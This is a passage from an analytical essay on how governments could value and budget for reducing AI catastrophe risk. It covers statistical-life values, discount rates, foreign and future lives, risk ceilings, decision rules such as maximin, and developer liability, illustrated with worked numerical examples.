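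Counting years favours the young, as in Adler's simulation. At £70,000 per healthy year and the 1.5% discount rate that Britain has used for health, saving a two-year-old with 77 healthy years left is worth £3.2 million, compared with £2.1 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left and £0.6 million for an 80-year-old with nine. An American analyst would normally use $14.2 million for each of them.

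### Whose deaths get a price

Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, tells analysts to value a child's health at least as highly as an adult's unless they have compelling evidence against doing so. Most agencies use the same value for everyone. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates products such as cots and toys, proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at about twice an adult's, in line with many of the surveys that Robinson and colleagues reviewed. It is unclear whether the commission still follows that approach. EPA once valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less in some calculations, but stopped in 2003 after a public outcry.

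EPA made a much bigger change in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines. It stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had suggested more certainty than the science supported. It still estimates what its rules cost industry, but these health benefits now add nothing to the dollar total of benefits, whatever the VSL.

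Researchers have studied deaths from air pollution for decades. If uncertainty is a good enough reason to leave those deaths out of the total, an agency could easily use it to leave out an AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

### One catastrophe, six answers

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The lower rate reflects how people trade consumption now for consumption later, and the higher one the average pre-tax return on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, falling gradually for effects more than 50 years away. President Trump ordered the withdrawal of that revision in January 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. Searches up to November 2026 found no later replacement, so 3% and 7% appear to be in force.

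Britain's discount rates are in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. Until recently, the Treasury used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommended starting at 3%, partly because British growth has been slower than the growth assumed in the old rate. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the chancellor confirmed the 3% rate in the autumn Budget.

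Suppose a policy is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise do $1 trillion of damage in 50 years.

| Rule | Yearly rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular, higher rate | 7% | $34 billion |
| US, 2003 circular, lower rate | 3% | $228 billion |
| US, 2023 revision (withdrawn) | 2% | $372 billion |
| UK, before the 2026 change | 3.5% for 30 years, then 3% | $197 billion |
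| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommended | 3% for 30 years, then 2.5% | $251 billion |
| Freeman and Groom's rate for "social insurance" | 1.5% for 30 years, then 1% | $524 billion |

It is unclear which British rate now applies after year 30. If it is still 3%, the present value is $228 billion, the same as under the lower American rate.

The table holds the damage at $1 trillion, which is reasonable for buildings but less so for lives, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. Britain has allowed for this by discounting health at only 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would instead raise the value of health by about 2% a year and then discount it like everything else, which gives nearly the same answer.

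### Is AI safety a kind of insurance?

The lowest discount rate in the table is for projects that protect society against severe shocks and do the most good when the economy is doing very badly. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness and some counter-terrorism measures as examples. They discount these projects less because an extra pound matters more to people whose incomes have collapsed. It isn't clear whether the Treasury has adopted this exception.

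Work that limits the damage from a large AI-driven cyberattack would probably qualify. Preventing extinction is a harder case, because an AI that could kill everyone could probably also make people much richer, so the people the spending saved might be better off than we are. The argument about collapsed incomes wouldn't apply to them, although their greater wealth would also raise the monetary value of their lives.

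The old 3.5% rate already included one percentage point for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom note that this allowance covered existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If all of it had been extinction risk, humanity would have had only a 37% chance of surviving a century. The allowance also had the odd effect that Growiec and Prettner described, making future benefits count for less in a more dangerous world.

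Freeman and Groom keep the extra percentage point but justify it differently. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least, which justifies a higher discount rate for their benefits. Fear of rare disasters now has the opposite effect, lowering the basic rate by half a point, because people who fear a crash have more reason to save.

In a passage on the environment, they also suggest handling irreversible harms with real options analysis, which values the chance to wait and learn. The method would suit decisions about releasing AI. Suppose releasing a system today has a 90% chance of gaining $100 billion and a 10% chance of an irreversible $500 billion loss. The expected gain is $40 billion, so the release looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would show for certain which outcome would occur, the company could wait and release the system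 only if it was safe. At a 3% discount rate, the expected gain from that plan is worth $87 billion today.

### Do foreigners count?

The 2003 circular tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report effects on other countries separately. The 2023 revision gave agencies more room to include foreign effects in the main total. Older British guidance from 2003 also kept effects on non-residents separate.

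This choice has mattered most for the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage everywhere in the world, and its figure for 2020 was about $50 a ton at a 3% discount rate. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and got about $7 at the same rate and $1 at 7%. In 2023 the EPA counted the whole world again, used a discount rate of about 2% and got $190. The second Trump administration withdrew the government's estimates and told agencies in 2025 not to put a price on climate damage unless the law required it.

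Supporters of the domestic figure argue that Americans elect the government and pay for its rules. Opponents reply that Americans also suffer from foreign emissions, which other countries will do less to cut if the United States ignores the harm it does abroad. This reply is at least as strong for AI, since a laboratory in any country could cause a catastrophe that kills Americans.

A government that counts foreigners must still decide how much to value their lives. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that the average value of a statistical life (VSL) was $6.4 million in high-income countries and $107,000 in low-income ones. *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014), by the legal scholars Arden Rowell and Lesley Wexler, found that American agencies had no consistent approach to this problem.

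For a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the differences are large:

| Who counts, and at what value | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Americans only, at $14.2 million each | $4.8 billion |
| Everyone, with VSLs in proportion to national income | About $19 billion |
| Everyone, at $14.2 million each | $116 billion |

If the programme costs $10 billion, it fails under the first rule and passes under the other two. Under the second rule, Americans account for a quarter of the benefit, although they are only about 4% of the people protected.

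### Do people in the future count?

The American and British governments both count harm to later generations, within limits. If a rule has important effects on those generations, a 2003 circular lets American agencies add a calculation with a lower but positive discount rate. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) includes extra instructions for policies whose effects are more than 50 years away and involve large, practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations.

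But since 2018 HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years. An analyst who follows that limit today gives some weight to a death in 2140 but none to a death in 2160. Freeman and Groom recommend examining people's welfare directly for effects beyond that point. They also recommend that officials publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately.

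Neither government has a standard way to value people whose existence depends on the decision. Analysts normally start from a fixed population forecast and estimate how a policy changes the lives of the people in it. For extinction, an analyst could multiply the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, but would have no official figure for the people never born. In practice, the manuals therefore come close to a person-affecting view, although nobody argued that they should.

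### What AI rules have counted

American executive agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their major regulations, but legislatures don't have to do this for laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Legislative staff estimated what the bill would cost the state budget, which is a much narrower question than whether its benefits to the public would exceed its costs.

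California's privacy agency did have to make a broader assessment of its draft rules on automated decisions, privacy risks and cybersecurity audits. In 2024 it estimated that the rules would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The benefits it valued in dollars would come mainly from reducing cybercrime.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed EU AI Act estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk systems would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, excluding the cost of verifying compliance. It described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights mostly in words. It doesn't cover the part of the act that deals most directly with catastrophic risk, the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, because legislators added those duties later, during negotiations.

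The British government published an impact assessment with its 2023 white paper on AI. The assessment compared using existing regulators with creating a new central one. The government has not passed a general law on frontier AI, which would need a fuller assessment.

Searches up to November 2026 found no official assessment of an AI rule in the United States, the EU or the UK that put a value on lowering the chance of a global catastrophe. They also found none that counted people who would never be born if AI caused human extinction. Such an assessment may exist, but including these effects isn't a routine part of making AI rules.

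The omission could easily change a decision. California has about 39 million people. If each death prevented is valued at $14.2 million, a rule that lowered every resident's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about $5.5 billion, more than the first-year cost of the privacy agency's draft rules.

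## Can spending be set without pricing the missing preferences?

An official may be able to set a safety budget without settling what a child's life is worth or whether people who would never be born count. She might show that the benefits with an agreed price already cover the cost, or use a method that doesn't price lives.

### How much risk must a programme remove?

In a break-even analysis, the analyst starts with a programme's cost and works backwards to the smallest benefit that would justify it. Take the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety, with the cautious inputs from their US calculation: $7 million a life, 330 million Americans, a catastrophe that kills five-ninths of them, and ten years of discounting at 7%. Preventing a certain catastrophe would be worth

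330 million × 5/9 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $652 trillion

Dividing $10 billion by $652 trillion gives about 0.0015 percentage points, the 1 in 65,000 mentioned earlier. The break-even figure and the variations below are not Shulman and Thornley's.

| Input changed | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 1 in 65,000 |
| A life is worth $14.2 million, the current transport figure | 0.0008 | 1 in 132,000 |
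| Discounting at 3% | 0.0010 | 1 in 95,000 |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 0.0009 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Children count for nothing | 0.0020 | 1 in 51,000 |
| The programme costs $100 billion | 0.0153 | 1 in 6,500 |

Leaving all children out of the calculation raises the required cut by only about a quarter, so an official who can't decide what a child's safety is worth may still be able to set spending.

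She can also work out how large a missing value would have to be to justify the spending. Suppose experts think the $10 billion would lower the risk by only 1 in 200,000. The benefit to Americans is then worth about $3.3 billion, so the programme passes only if the benefit to everyone she left out is worth at least twice that. If she values foreigners' lives in proportion to national income, the benefit to them is about three times the benefit to Americans, so she could approve the programme without deciding anything about future people or animals.

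Break-even analysis works only if the person setting the budget can put a lower limit on the benefit. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they can't say which benefits in that range are likely. By the same reasoning, they shouldn't ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and at least $600 million of good. But if the harm and the good could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, they can't use break-even analysis to decide. AI safety spending may present the same problem, because the research might achieve nothing.

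### Setting a ceiling on risk

A government could instead fix an acceptable probability of catastrophe and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. An industry paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), explains that such limits typically combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

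The 1% comes from a judgement about what the United States could achieve alone. The group starts from the 18-month scenario that Gan also uses, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe. It thinks regulation could reduce that to about 40% without letting China get ahead. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40% risk comes to roughly 1% a month for each company. If the regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only about 0.6% a month.

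The group calls the 1% cap "enormously high" in one sense, noting that US aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody derived the 1% from what the public would accept, let alone from what children or future people would accept.

Gan's paper on ceilings and deadlines shows what keeping such a promise might require. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no advance in capability may arrive more than a year late. In one plan, the laboratory does only safety research for a year and then resumes development at its original pace. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can follow the old schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half and use the rest for safety research.

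The plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the baseline. Customers get no service for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure the research was fully productive, 7.5 months of preparation would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

If the research is fully productive, the year-long plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe and the shorter plan leaves 8%. Both are within the ceiling, so a regulator who cares only about the ceiling should choose the plan that loses fewer services. To judge whether the other plan is worth the additional lost services, she has to weigh those services against lives, and Gan deliberately reports the two separately.

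A rough comparison strongly favours the safer plan. Even if AI services were worth as much as everything Americans consume, the extra loss would be about $25,000 a person over five years. A regulator who refuses to pay that for a 6-percentage-point cut in risk is valuing a life at less than about $420,000, so her choice of ceiling puts an implicit price on lives.

A ceiling on monthly risk protects a baby as fully as an adult, whatever her parents can afford, but she may have to live under it for longer. If a single company's risk stayed at 1% a month for ten years, humanity would have only about a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Gan's combined ceiling would permit a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months, though both plans do far better than that. A cap on total risk would solve this problem, but someone would still have to choose the total and decide whether to make it stricter for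 extinction because of the people who would never be born.

### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, an official might use maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that this may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. A decision-maker's regret is the difference between the result she gets and the best result she could have had if she had known the truth. Under this rule, she chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Gan's compute-allocation paper uses this rule to choose a fixed policy before anyone knows how safety research works.

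The scores in this example are invented.

| Policy | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Average result at a 5% risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −100 | +50 | +42.5 | 100 |
| Delay two years for safety work | −20 | +40 | +37 | 20 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

An official who maximises expected value should release the AI now. Under maximin she should ban it, because the ban can't do worse than zero. Under minimax regret she should choose the delay, which never leaves her more than 20 points below the best she could have done.

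Maximin has an advantage when some of the people affected can't state their preferences. The official needs to know only that extinction is the worst outcome, not how much worse it is, so she doesn't have to decide whether the −100 includes people who would never be born. Minimax regret does depend on that number. If counting future people multiplied the losses in the "dangerous" column by more than 2.5, the delay's largest regret would exceed 50 and she should choose the ban, unless she also counted what later generations would lose under a ban.

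John Rawls thought maximin was suitable only when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The condition about gains is hard to meet for AI. By Jones's formula, a rich person gains little from becoming richer, but a man with cancer may care about a cure more than anything else. Someone born in 2060 would lose much less from a short delay, so maximin suits her better than him.

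The bigger difficulty is that delay has worst cases too. The think tank IFP lists new cures among the benefits we could lose by slowing AI. Suppose the official adds the possibility of a plague next year that only advanced AI could stop. If the plague came, immediate release would score +50, the delay −120 and the ban −150. The worst results for release, the delay and the ban are now −100, −120 and −150, so under maximin she should release the AI immediately, however unlikely the plague is. Release is now also the best choice under minimax regret.

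Sunstein had made a similar objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. In *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), published by the Cato Institute, he argues that the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. His 2024 paper discusses a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that covers only realistic threats. That might exclude the plague, but deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough judgement about probability. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein concludes that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulation, though he allows exceptions, including some cases where officials can't assign probabilities.

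Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, doubts that officials can avoid probabilities, because they have to choose something and their choice implies a view of the odds. In the original table, someone who maximises expected value should choose the delay over immediate release only if the chance that AI is dangerous is above 11%, and the ban over the delay only if it is above 67%. Sunstein thinks some probabilities are too arbitrary to act on, and borrows an example from Jon Elster, who asked whether anyone would rely on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. That is a fair point about Norway, but an official who bans AI because of its dangers should be able to say whether she thinks 67% is remotely plausible.

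### Ranking projects by the risk they remove

An official with a fixed budget can buy as much safety as the money allows. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposes ranking measures by how much they reduce the chance of global catastrophe per dollar. The official funds the best ones first, until she runs out of money or reaches a target. Barrett avoids the value of a statistical life (VSL) partly because published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity.

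Suppose that lowering the risk by one in a million costs $20 million through better testing of AI models, $40 million through interpretability research and $1 billion through underground refuges. The official should fund them in that order, but she can't tell from the ranking whether to build the refuges. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a one-in-a-million reduction is worth about $650 million to Americans, so the refuges are worth their cost only if she also counts the benefits to foreigners or future people.

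Barrett's method can also value research into which measures work, without putting a price on a life. Suppose the best project known today lowers the risk by one in a million for $100 million, and a study would reveal another that lowers it by three in a million for $150 million. At today's price the larger cut would cost $300 million, so the study is worth up to $150 million. If the study has only a 20% chance of finding the better project, it is worth up to $30 million.

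The ranking still depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose a vaccine programme lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people by ten in a million, and an AI programme at the same cost lowers the chance of extinction by six in a million. If both events count as global catastrophes, the vaccines come first. On average, the vaccine programme would save about 50,000 living people and the AI programme about 48,000. Counting future people as well would put the AI programme far ahead.

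### Making developers pay for harm

Liability would leave more of the decision to the laboratories, which know more about their own systems than an official does. If a laboratory faces a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and the law makes it pay for the damage, it has reason to spend up to $100 million to prevent the accident.

The incentive is weaker when the damage exceeds what the laboratory owns. A laboratory worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident costs it an expected $500 million instead of $10 billion. A government could require laboratories to buy insurance, which would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to charge dangerous laboratories more. But insurers can't cover unlimited losses either. American nuclear plants must carry insurance, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what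 the industry owes after an accident, currently to roughly $16 billion.

Extinction is uninsurable because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. An insurer could sell a policy against it for a dollar and never lose money, so the premium would contain no information about the risk.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents if their conduct also risked a much larger disaster. Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. At the usual value of a statistical life, the extinction risk is an expected loss to Americans of $3.3 billion. The court would have to add $33 billion to the damages in that lawsuit for the developer to pay the full $3.3 billion on average.

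To calculate the $33 billion, the court would have to put a value on each life and decide whether to include people who would never be born. Ordinary damages for a death offer little guidance, because courts often base them on the income the victim's family has lost. A two-year-old has no income, and people who are never born have no relatives to sue on their behalf.
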